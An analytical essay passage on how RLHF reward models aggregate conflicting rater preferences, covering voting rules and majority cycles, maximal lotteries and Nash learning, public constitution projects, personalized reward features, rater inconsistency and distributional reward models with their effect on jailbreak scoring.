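Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, has a better claim to the majority's authority. Developers in effect use it when they keep only the majority's choice on each pair. A response that beats every rival, as A does here, always comes first. But the rule ignores the size of each majority, so A's 55-to-45 win over C counts as much as B's unanimous one.

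Ordinary RLHF does follow majorities in one setting, when a single rater judges each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof of this by Xiao and coauthors. But the "majority" on any pair is then one person, who may disagree with most of the population.

### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes there is no majority ranking to follow. This happens in the 23-voter example that Conitzer and colleagues use to show that voting rules can give different results. The example has three responses, here called K, L and M.

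| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | K, L, M |
| 4 | K, M, L |
| 9 | L, M, K |
| 4 | M, K, L |
| 2 | M, L, K |

Response K beats response L by 12 votes to 11, L beats response M by 13 to 10, and M beats K by 15 to 8. Each voter is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever response a chatbot gives, most voters prefer a particular one of the other two. Under Copeland's rule, all three tie. Borda scoring puts M narrowly ahead of L, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer L to M.

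No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in raters' majority preferences. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up to about 2.08, so the first response would have to score that much more than itself. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

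A more capable reward model may not solve this. A reward model first describes each response as a list of numbers, and it can give different scores only to responses with different descriptions. Dong and colleagues prove that the error has two parts, one from crude descriptions that lump together responses people would distinguish, and one from disagreement that no single score can represent. The second part tends to grow as finer descriptions reveal more cycles. In experiments with artificial data and with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest when the descriptions were moderately detailed.

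It is hard to say how common cycles are among raters. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by Liu and coauthors under which a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't be true of every population, since people who all share one ranking never produce a cycle. The economist Duncan Black identified a less extreme exception in 1948. If responses differ only in length, and each rater likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction, majority preferences never form a cycle. Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, so many everyday prompts may produce no cycles. Cycles are more of a worry when responses differ in several ways, such as length, tone and caution.

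### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Choosing a response at random, with suitable odds, can respect majorities without breaking a cycle arbitrarily. A maximal lottery is a set of odds that no other set can beat. If we draw one response from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first response as prefer the second.

For the 23 voters, the lottery gives each response a weight equal to the winning margin between the other two. L beats M by 3 votes, so K gets a weight of 3. M beats K by 7, so L gets 7, and K beats L by 1, so M gets 1. The lottery therefore picks K about 27 percent of the time, L 64 percent and M 9 percent. To check this, suppose a rival always offers K. L loses to K by 1 vote but has a weight of 7, while M beats K by 7 votes but has a weight of 1, so the two cancel out. The same happens if the rival always offers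 L or M. The lottery picks M least often, although M has the highest Borda score.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts what share of raters would prefer the first. They don't convert these predictions into a score for each response, so the preference model can represent a cycle. They then train the language model against opponents made from its earlier versions, rewarding it for responses that more raters would prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

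Halpern and colleagues explain that the equilibrium for a single prompt is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, developers penalize both sides for drifting, which shifts the equilibrium towards the starting model. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't disturb a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can.

Following majorities this closely can be bad for people in the minority. In the A, B and C example, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery always picks A, and 45 percent of raters always get the response they like least. Borda scoring would have avoided this. Nash learning doesn't make the reward represent a particular person either, since the model of raters' preferences still combines everyone's comparisons without recording who made them.

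### What legitimacy requires beyond counting votes

Even if a developer followed the majority, users would still want to know how the voters were chosen. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers use a lottery to choose members who resemble the population. The people affected could also elect representatives, or pass their vote to someone they trust. A lottery gives people who weren't chosen some reason to accept the outcome, because they had a fair chance of taking part. With paid online work, who signs up depends mainly on who needs the work and has access to it. Conitzer and colleagues add that some people, such as small children, would need someone to speak for them.

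Pooling comparisons makes it harder to give raters equal weight, because raters who judge more pairs have more influence. Developers can correct this by giving each of those raters' comparisons less weight, but they need a record of who made each comparison, and pooled training discards that record.

Voters usually know what they are deciding, but a rater chooses between two particular responses and doesn't find out what general rule the reward model learns from the choice. Someone who prefers a blunt answer to a question about a faulty boiler hasn't agreed that a chatbot should be blunt with recently bereaved people. Raters generally can't inspect the reward model either, because companies keep it private.

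Users can complain about a chatbot, but the company decides whether to collect new comparisons and train again. A real right to contest the reward would require a body that must hear complaints and can order a change, as many courts can when someone challenges a law.

A majority also has no right to make certain decisions. If most raters enjoy a response that mocks disabled people, even a fair vote gives disabled people no reason to accept that response. Constitutions protect some rights from ordinary majorities. A reward model has no such limits unless developers add them, for example by training the language model to refuse certain requests whatever raters prefer.

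### Minorities that lose every time

People accept losing a vote more easily when they expect to win others. If the same 55 percent win every time, the other 45 percent have no influence, even though everyone has an equal vote. This is a particular danger with a reward model because a developer fits it once and then uses it to score millions of answers.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study how a group could choose a rule for repeated use without shutting out a minority. They assume that each person ranks items by a weighted sum of features, as someone might rank a chatbot's responses by detail, warmth and other qualities. A rule is proportional if a group making up 40 percent of the population agrees with at least 40 percent of the rule's pairwise comparisons in the long run, and likewise for groups of other sizes.

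Each person's weights can be drawn as an arrow. Two people always agree if their arrows point the same way and always disagree if they point in opposite directions. For angles in between, if the items vary equally in every direction, the share of comparisons on which two people agree is 1 minus the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The usual way to combine people's weights is to average them, but Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows.

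For a majority of 60 percent and a minority of 40 percent, the two methods give these results.

| Angle between the groups | Method | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Average | 81% | 69% |
| 90° | Angular mean | 80% | 70% |
| 150° | Average | 79% | 38% |
| 150° | Angular mean | 67% | 50% |
| 180° | Average | 100% | 0% |
| 180° | Angular mean | 60% | 40% |

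The choice of method hardly matters when the groups want different but compatible things, but when they want opposite things, averaging cancels the minority's weights and leaves the majority's ranking intact. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is proportional in the long run if items vary equally in every direction. They also prove that no fixed rule of this kind can guarantee proportionality within each batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

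The researchers tested several methods on three sets of real preferences, including one from the Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the original data people were fairly similar, and every method was proportional. When the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more, the angular mean was considerably more proportional than averaging and often more so than Borda scoring. A method that can adjust its ranking for each batch was more proportional still.

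Suppose the two groups are complete opposites, with the majority caring only about getting long answers and the minority only about getting short ones. To agree with the minority 40 percent of the time, the compromise arrow has to put most of its weight on something that neither group cares about, such as British spelling. Its agreement with the minority is then more or less luck. This is fair in much the way that drawing lots is, but a user who wanted a short answer might reasonably prefer to ask for one.

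Proportionality also counts every comparison equally, so a minority could win on trivial matters and lose on the ones it cares about most. Proportionality makes little sense for questions of fact, since a group that is wrong about the safe dose of a drug has no claim to decide a share of the answers. The method also needs each person's weights, or at least each group's, which a pooled reward model doesn't provide.

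### Asking the public

Two AI companies have tried to give the public a more deliberate say. They asked people about written rules, or used people's judgments to revise them, instead of relying only on comparisons to train a reward.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, though they couldn't select for race. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data.

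Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and propose their own. Here the statements were rules for a chatbot, and participants could agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied the first 21, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

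Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and chose statements by this score rather than by total votes. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, which would have narrowly missed the cutoff of about 0.723. The method was meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". If one group had 90 percent of the participants, a statement supported by 95 percent of that group and 20 percent of the other would have almost 88 percent support overall, but would score only 0.19.

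This protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. With two groups, Polis would probably count a small religious community as part of one of them. The researchers also chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

Huang and colleagues then used Constitutional AI to train one language model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused to answer. They acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution, so these results don't establish that the public got the behaviour it voted for.

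Anthropic called its efforts "very preliminary", and their direct effect on its products was small. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's work was more international but gave participants less control. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied a new version of the company's Model Spec, mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. A fuller study followed that August. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

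OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure isn't fully independent evidence that the public supports the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Some groups may also have disagreed much more often than this average suggests.

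To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI used both an automated process and a researcher who read the participants' explanations. The researcher caught things the automated process missed, such as participants' wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They had reason to look beyond the rankings, because participants judged one conversation at a time and so weren't considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run a mass campaign of political manipulation. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

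OpenAI has since said, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is investing in public feedback of this kind. Participants in the Anthropic project had considerable power over an experimental model, while OpenAI's participants could only give advice, though on rules for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Neither project let a representative group set binding rules for a company's main product.

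### When the majority is wrong

Even a binding and well-run vote can endorse something terrible. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which about 30 percent of adults worldwide say that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. In much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia, most people reject homosexuality, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations. A chatbot trained on a reward that followed local majorities would give advice that reflects such views.

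Kazeev and Phan would therefore restrict what public preferences can decide. Developers would train AI systems to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and no vote could override these. Preferences would still decide matters such as tone, and trade-offs with no objectively right answer, such as how much weight career advice should give to family obligations. They answer the objection that this is undemocratic by arguing that a fair process can produce bad rules. They add that current training already follows the preferences of the raters a company paid, rather than those of the public.

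A democrat can accept much of this. Legitimacy gives people a reason to go along with a decision for now, even while they argue that it is wrong. Democracies also limit their majorities through constitutional rights, but the proposed floor isn't a list of rights. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules should apply predictably and evenly to everyone, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. The lawfulness part of the floor therefore doesn't protect gay people where the law itself punishes them.

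Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate, and experts have shared the prejudices of their time. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a floor based on expert opinion in 1970 would have presented that view as fact. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons for it, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. How much this protects people depends on whether anyone other than the developer can rule on the challenges.

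## Does a separate reward model for each person solve the problem?

People need votes and compromises when they have to share a result. But most chatbot answers go to one person, so a developer could try to train a separate reward model for each user. Few people would make the tens of thousands of comparisons that a reward model usually learns from. Personalized reward models therefore learn most of what they need from everyone's comparisons and only a little from each person's own.

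### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a simple version. It gives person h's reward for response y to prompt x as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 × φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 × φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd × φ_d(x, y).

Each φ is a feature of the response, such as how detailed it is, and has the same value for everyone. The weights w say how much person h likes or dislikes each feature. The method has four steps:

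1. The developer collects ordinary comparisons, but keeps an anonymous label showing who made each one.
2. A neural network computes d features for each response instead of one score, and every rater gets a list of d weights. Training adjusts the features and the weights together. It lowers the usual loss, scoring each comparison with the weights of whoever made it.
3. When a new user arrives, the developer asks for a few comparisons, leaves the features alone and fits only that user's weights.
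4. The developer uses the resulting reward to choose or train the responses that this user gets.

No one specifies what the network's features should mean. The third step is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is quick and reliable because its loss has no local minima other than the global one.

Suppose two features happen to measure detail and clarity. Different weights on those features can then produce each group's ranking in the A, B and C example.

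| Response | Detail | Clarity | Reward for the 55 percent (weights 1 and 1) | Reward for the 45 percent (weights −1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With these rewards, 55 percent of users would get A and 45 percent would get B, so everyone would get their favourite. A pooled reward with strong training gives nearly everyone B. Switching from the pooled reward to separate ones would therefore move the larger group from its second choice to its first, but the smaller group would gain almost nothing.

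Suppose a new user makes twenty comparisons. In ten of them, the two responses differ only by one unit of detail, and the user picks the more detailed response three times. The best weight on detail satisfies σ(w) = 0.3, which gives w = ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. In the other ten, the responses differ only by one unit of clarity, and the user picks the clearer one eight times, which gives a weight of about 1.39. The user's rewards are then −1.16 for A, 1.93 for B and −0.85 for C, the same ranking as the smaller group's. If the user had picked the more detailed response four times instead of three, A would have ranked above C, so twenty comparisons are enough here to find a plausible favourite but not to settle the rest of the ranking.

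### How many raters, and how different?

A company also has to decide how many people to ask before any new user arrives. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on new people can differ from its average loss in training. For a model fixed in advance, the main part of the bound is

√(2g × (V₁/n + V₂) / m),

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, and g depends on how confident we want to be. V₁ measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and V₂ how much the average loss varies from person to person. Asking the same raters more questions shrinks only the V₁ part, whereas adding raters shrinks everything.

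Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, V₁ and V₂ are both 0.05, and the company can afford 1,000 comparisons. If ten raters make 100 each, the full bound at 95 percent confidence is about 0.35, which is nearly useless. If 1,000 raters make one each, it is about 0.03.

To learn that some people like detail and others don't, a developer needs several answers from the same person. Labels identifying the raters don't help if nobody answers twice. Although the bound seems to favor asking each person a single question, it describes only how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people, not how low the loss can get. Barreto and colleagues also point out that if everyone agreed, personal weights would be extra numbers to estimate, and a pooled model would learn more from the same data.

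The raters also have to differ in ways that separate the features. If each rater weighted detail and clarity equally, their comparisons would reveal only the sum of the two, so a later user who liked clarity but disliked detail couldn't get a correct reward. In an early theoretical treatment of shared features, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by assuming that raters' weights vary in every direction.

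*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) replaces this with a weaker condition, that raters' weights cover the directions in which a mistake about the features could change somebody's best response. Kang measures success by regret, the value users lose by not getting the response they would like most. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If it fails, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for a broad class of learning methods. Weights that vary in every direction meet the condition, but for a model with 32 features, such variation requires at least 32 raters with suitably different weights.

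The practical meaning of this result is less clear. Kang tested it only in simulations, and the online simulations used ten users and ten features. The theorems cover a fixed set of users who each prefer their favourite response to the next best by a definite margin, but real users often find two responses about equally good. Kang's theorem for comparisons collected in advance also proves a fast learning rate without the diversity condition, which suggests that the fast rate depends largely on the other assumptions.

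### How much better are the predictions?

The most favourable results come from simulated people. Barreto and colleagues invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model didn't receive these properties and had to learn its own features from about 61,000 examples. The researchers tested it on 500 simulated users not used in training. With ten comparisons from a user, it predicted that user's choices about 70 percent of the time. Thirty were enough for it to adapt well, and more helped only slightly. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number and variety of raters.

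One of their results should worry a company that has already discarded its raters' labels. The researchers took an ordinary pooled model and refitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged, apparently because the features it had learned without those labels didn't capture how people differ. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance, although newer language models might.

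Simulated raters never change their minds, so 70 percent is probably optimistic for real ones. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on people whose comparisons had not appeared in training. One dataset was PRISM, which records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by reward models built on the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama.

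| Method | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| LoRe | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| EpiPersona | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

LoRe, which has the same architecture as the method of Barreto and colleagues, did worse on PRISM than a method that ignores individual differences. Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) compresses a person's earlier choices into a short numerical code and feeds it to the reward model. EpiPersona matches a person's feedback to a limited set of shared "personas" and then combines these with the current conversation.

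On PRISM, the best personalized model beat the pooled one by 3.7 points with the smaller language model and by 1.4 points with the larger. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the first gain is clear. On the Arena data, the margins are over 5 points, too wide to establish much. The researchers were also comparing their own method with rivals they had trained themselves. Kang describes the wider evidence as mixed and cites work by Rezk and coauthors in which pooled rewards often did as well as or better than personalized ones.

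*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate personal taste from general quality. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those that followed the list and about 1.5 to those that avoided it. The best reward model picked the response that followed the list between 72 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the topic.

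Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization, but it is hard to interpret. By default, the models were given only the question and the responses, so they were right up to three quarters of the time with no information about the user. Differences in general quality probably helped, since annotators also rated the rejected responses less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. The highest-scoring model, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written the responses. Among reward models fine-tuned on other people's comparisons, variational preference learning beat the pooled model by about 10 and 6 points on two topics and trailed it by 1 on the third. The benchmark has only one question from each user, so it can't show whether such a lead comes from learning about individuals.

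In another experiment in the same paper, Ma and colleagues gave ordinary reward models a user's past questions as raw text, and accuracy fell. When a separate model first turned those questions into an explicit list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. A record of someone's behaviour seems to be most useful to a reward model once the preferences behind it have been stated explicitly.

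The largest reported improvement comes from Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They trained several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given prompt. Adjusting the router with 50 comparisons raised accuracy on one dataset by 25.8 points when the experts had been trained to specialise, and by 9.6 points when they hadn't. Both gains are measured against the same model before adjustment, so they can't be compared directly with the 1 to 4 points on PRISM.

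A person might have to supply about 10 to 50 comparisons, and present evidence suggests that this improves accuracy with real people by only a few points. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on the model's mistakes, because for users with strong dislikes, a wrong guess about their preferences can be worse than a compromise. Suppose a personalized model identifies the right group for 60 percent of users in the A, B and C example. Sixty percent then get their favourite, compared with 45 percent when everyone gets B. But 18 percent of all users, the misclassified part of the smaller group, now get A, their least favourite, whereas nobody gets their least favourite when everyone gets B.

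### Who chose the features?

Accuracy matters most to the complaint that a pooled reward serves few people well. The grounding complaint was that a pooled reward has no authority because it doesn't reflect what any one person wants. A personalized reward seems to answer this only in part. It is meant to express one person's desires, but only the weights come from that person. The features come from the raters, so a user who cares about something that none of the raters cared about has no weight that can express it.

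Suppose a woman who learned English as an adult wants answers without idioms. If idioms made no difference to the raters, the shared features probably don't include them. She always picks the answer with fewer idioms, which is also the shorter one in eight pairs out of ten. If the features measure only detail and clarity, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit of detail and are equally clear, her fitted weight on detail is about −1.39, as if she disliked detail. When she later asks about a tenancy agreement, a long answer in plain words will get a lower reward than a short one full of idioms. Another hundred comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

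Theorists usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. Park and colleagues, for example, assume that each person's true reward is a weighted sum of the shared features. Researchers who train robots from human feedback have discussed the problem more directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite set of features as a "truncation" of the full range of possible rewards, so the choice of features limits what a robot can learn about anyone. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot detects which features a person's earlier input left unsettled and asks about those. This should help it learn more from a small number of comparisons, but the questions concern features already on a list. They would help if the list included idioms and the woman's earlier choices had left it unclear how much idioms mattered to her.

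Developers can add more features. Barreto and colleagues found that with 32 or more, their model did almost as well for simulated users with very different tastes as for those with similar tastes. They also warn that with too many features and parameters, the system may turn into a separate reward model for each rater and lose the benefit of sharing. Developers can also write extra features by hand, but someone first has to realise that idioms matter.

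I don't think shared features refute the claim that the reward expresses the person's own desires. Someone who orders from a restaurant menu gets what they chose, even though somebody else wrote the menu. But if the dish they wanted wasn't on the menu, their order is poor evidence of what they wanted.

### Choices without a preference behind them

Even a complete set of features would be of little use if people's choices didn't reflect settled preferences. Drawing on sixty years of research on surveys, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people's choices often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on some political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers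 non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Constructed preferences carry some information. Someone who picks one response over another in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. A third kind of answer reflects a measurement error, as when a rater misreads the task. Genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time and across wordings, fit with the person's other attitudes, and predict their behavior.

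To estimate how often people rate inconsistently, the researchers found pairs of very similar items that one person had scored on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about how harmful requests are. The paper also states that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs. That is hard to reconcile with 20 percent overall, unless a few consistent people supplied a large share of the pairs.

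People sometimes give very different scores to the same or equivalent exchanges. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for exactly the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to ratings in general.

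In PluriHarms, the inconsistency was also systematic, with the more consistent half of the participants rating requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Excluding the highly inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the pattern could arise simply because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think, so it isn't enough to conclude that careful people see more harm.

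These results are limited evidence about reward models because they concern scores on a scale, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person might score the same answer 60 on Monday and 80 on Friday but still prefer it to another answer on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their doubts are strongest about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or too harmful to give.

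Those are also the questions on which people would most want a reward to represent them, and unstable answers distort a personal estimate more than a pooled one. Random answers largely cancel out in a pool of thousands but not in a set of twenty, and one changed answer was enough to reverse A and C in the earlier example. Random answers also shrink the weights. If someone would pick the clearer response 80 percent of the time but guesses on a fifth of the questions, they will pick it only 74 percent of the time, and their estimated weight on clarity falls from 1.39 to about 1.05. Systematic effects are worse. If a person always picks whichever response comes first, and the first ones tend to be longer, the fit will include a preference for length that the person doesn't have.

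A developer could check for this with little extra work by repeating some of the questions. If a user makes thirty comparisons and five of them reappear later in a different order, the developer gets some evidence of which answers to trust. Repetition won't detect a consistent misunderstanding, though. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass the test, and the reward model will learn which answers they find comforting, which isn't what the developer meant to ask.

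### An estimate that the person can correct

Supporters of personalized rewards can accept all this and reply that an imperfect estimate of one person's preferences is still better grounded than a score that represents no particular person. A patient can ask a doctor to correct a wrong entry in their medical record because the record is about them. Similarly, the woman who dislikes idioms can say that a personalized reward gets her preferences wrong, and her actual preferences can make that claim true. A rater can't correct a pooled score this way, because a difference between the score and their own preferences doesn't show that the score is wrong.

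This reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that she can make the correction. In the method of Barreto and colleagues, her reward is a list of perhaps 32 numbers attached to unnamed features. She could supply more comparisons, but we have seen that these might not help. The specialised experts that Wang and colleagues trained are easier to interpret. On questions from the discussion site Reddit, training without any labels produced academic, professional, cooking and fiction experts, though accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower. In a separate test, changing the router's weights altered the model's preferences in predictable ways. However, a user who inspected these weights would mostly learn which subjects each expert handles, rather than find a statement like "you prefer short answers" that she could confirm or deny. A written list of her wishes, like the ones Ma and colleagues generated,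 would be much easier to correct, and she could add idioms to it herself.

Corrections are also less decisive when a person constructs the preference only on being asked. If a chatbot tells a user that he likes cautious medical advice, he may agree because it sounds sensible, and would perhaps have agreed if it had told him the opposite. His agreement gives the reward some authority, since he has now endorsed it, but it is weak evidence that the first estimate was right. Where he has no view at all, as may be the case with a routine greeting, the estimate can't be right or wrong. A personalized reward model will still produce a score for such cases, and the score will be treated as his. In this respect it is more misleading than a pooled reward, which nobody would mistake for his opinion.

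The answer to the grounding complaint therefore depends on the preference, even within one person. If a user consistently picks short answers and confirms this when asked, the reward for length is plainly their own. The same user's choices about an answer's political neutrality may be close to guesswork. A developer could allow for this by starting every user at the average weights and adjusting those weights only as far as the user's repeated and consistent answers justify. Much of each "personal" reward would then still come from the pool, particularly for new users.

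## Can a reward model keep the disagreement instead of averaging it?

Developers can't personalize rewards if they know nothing about a new user and have no record of which rater made which comparison. But the comparisons still contain evidence that people disagree. A reward model can keep some of that disagreement by giving each response a spread of scores or by containing several scoring functions that rank responses differently.

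### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the first approach distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, which together describe a bell curve of possible scores. To predict a comparison, it treats the two responses as if each drew a score from its own curve and the higher score won:

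P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If two means are 1 point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the response with the higher mean wins 92 percent of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it wins only 64 percent of the time. A close vote can therefore come from similar means or from wide spreads, and comparisons with other responses help to show which.

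The other version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each response a probability for every score on the list. It can exactly describe the A, B and C example, in which 55 percent of raters rank A over B over C and 45 percent rank B over C over A. B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A then beats B 55 percent of the time and C equally often, while B always beats C. Only A's score varies, which correctly identifies it as the divisive response.

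The spread doesn't mean that the developer has too little data. It represents hidden context, the influences on a comparison that the reward model can't see, and it would remain after unlimited comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much these influences matter with

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

The responses account for a share r² of the variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for the rest, 1 − r². In the A, B and C example, r² is about 0.19, so about four fifths of the variation comes from differences between the raters.

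The comparisons don't fully determine these numbers. If A's top score were 10 instead of 3, the model would predict the same comparisons, but r² would be 0.31, and A's mean would rise from 1.65 to 5.5, overtaking B's. A spread of scores is still an estimate from comparisons, so it can't measure how much anyone cares.

### An early test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on the Anthropic comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The version with means and standard deviations gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The version with a list of scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined data than for either half, so they detected that something was dividing the raters without any label for the instructions each rater had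 followed. But r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets under one version, because the two versions gave such different values on the same data.

They then used the spreads to make the reward more cautious. They ranked each response by the score it would fall below only 1 percent of the time, instead of by its average score. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. An answer that complied had a higher average score than a refusal but also a wider spread, so it ranked lower under the cautious method.

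The next table covers reward models trained on both halves together. It gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts on which each model scored a dangerous answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' choice of the more helpful of two harmless answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the dangerous answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
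| The same, with cautious scores | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with cautious scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious scores, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The improvement came from ranking responses by their worst plausible score, which the spreads made possible but didn't require. Ranking this way has drawbacks outside jailbreaks. In the A, B and C example, it produces the ranking B, C, A, although a majority prefers A to C. If a few percent of raters strongly objected to an accurate answer about contraception, that answer could lose to an evasive one.

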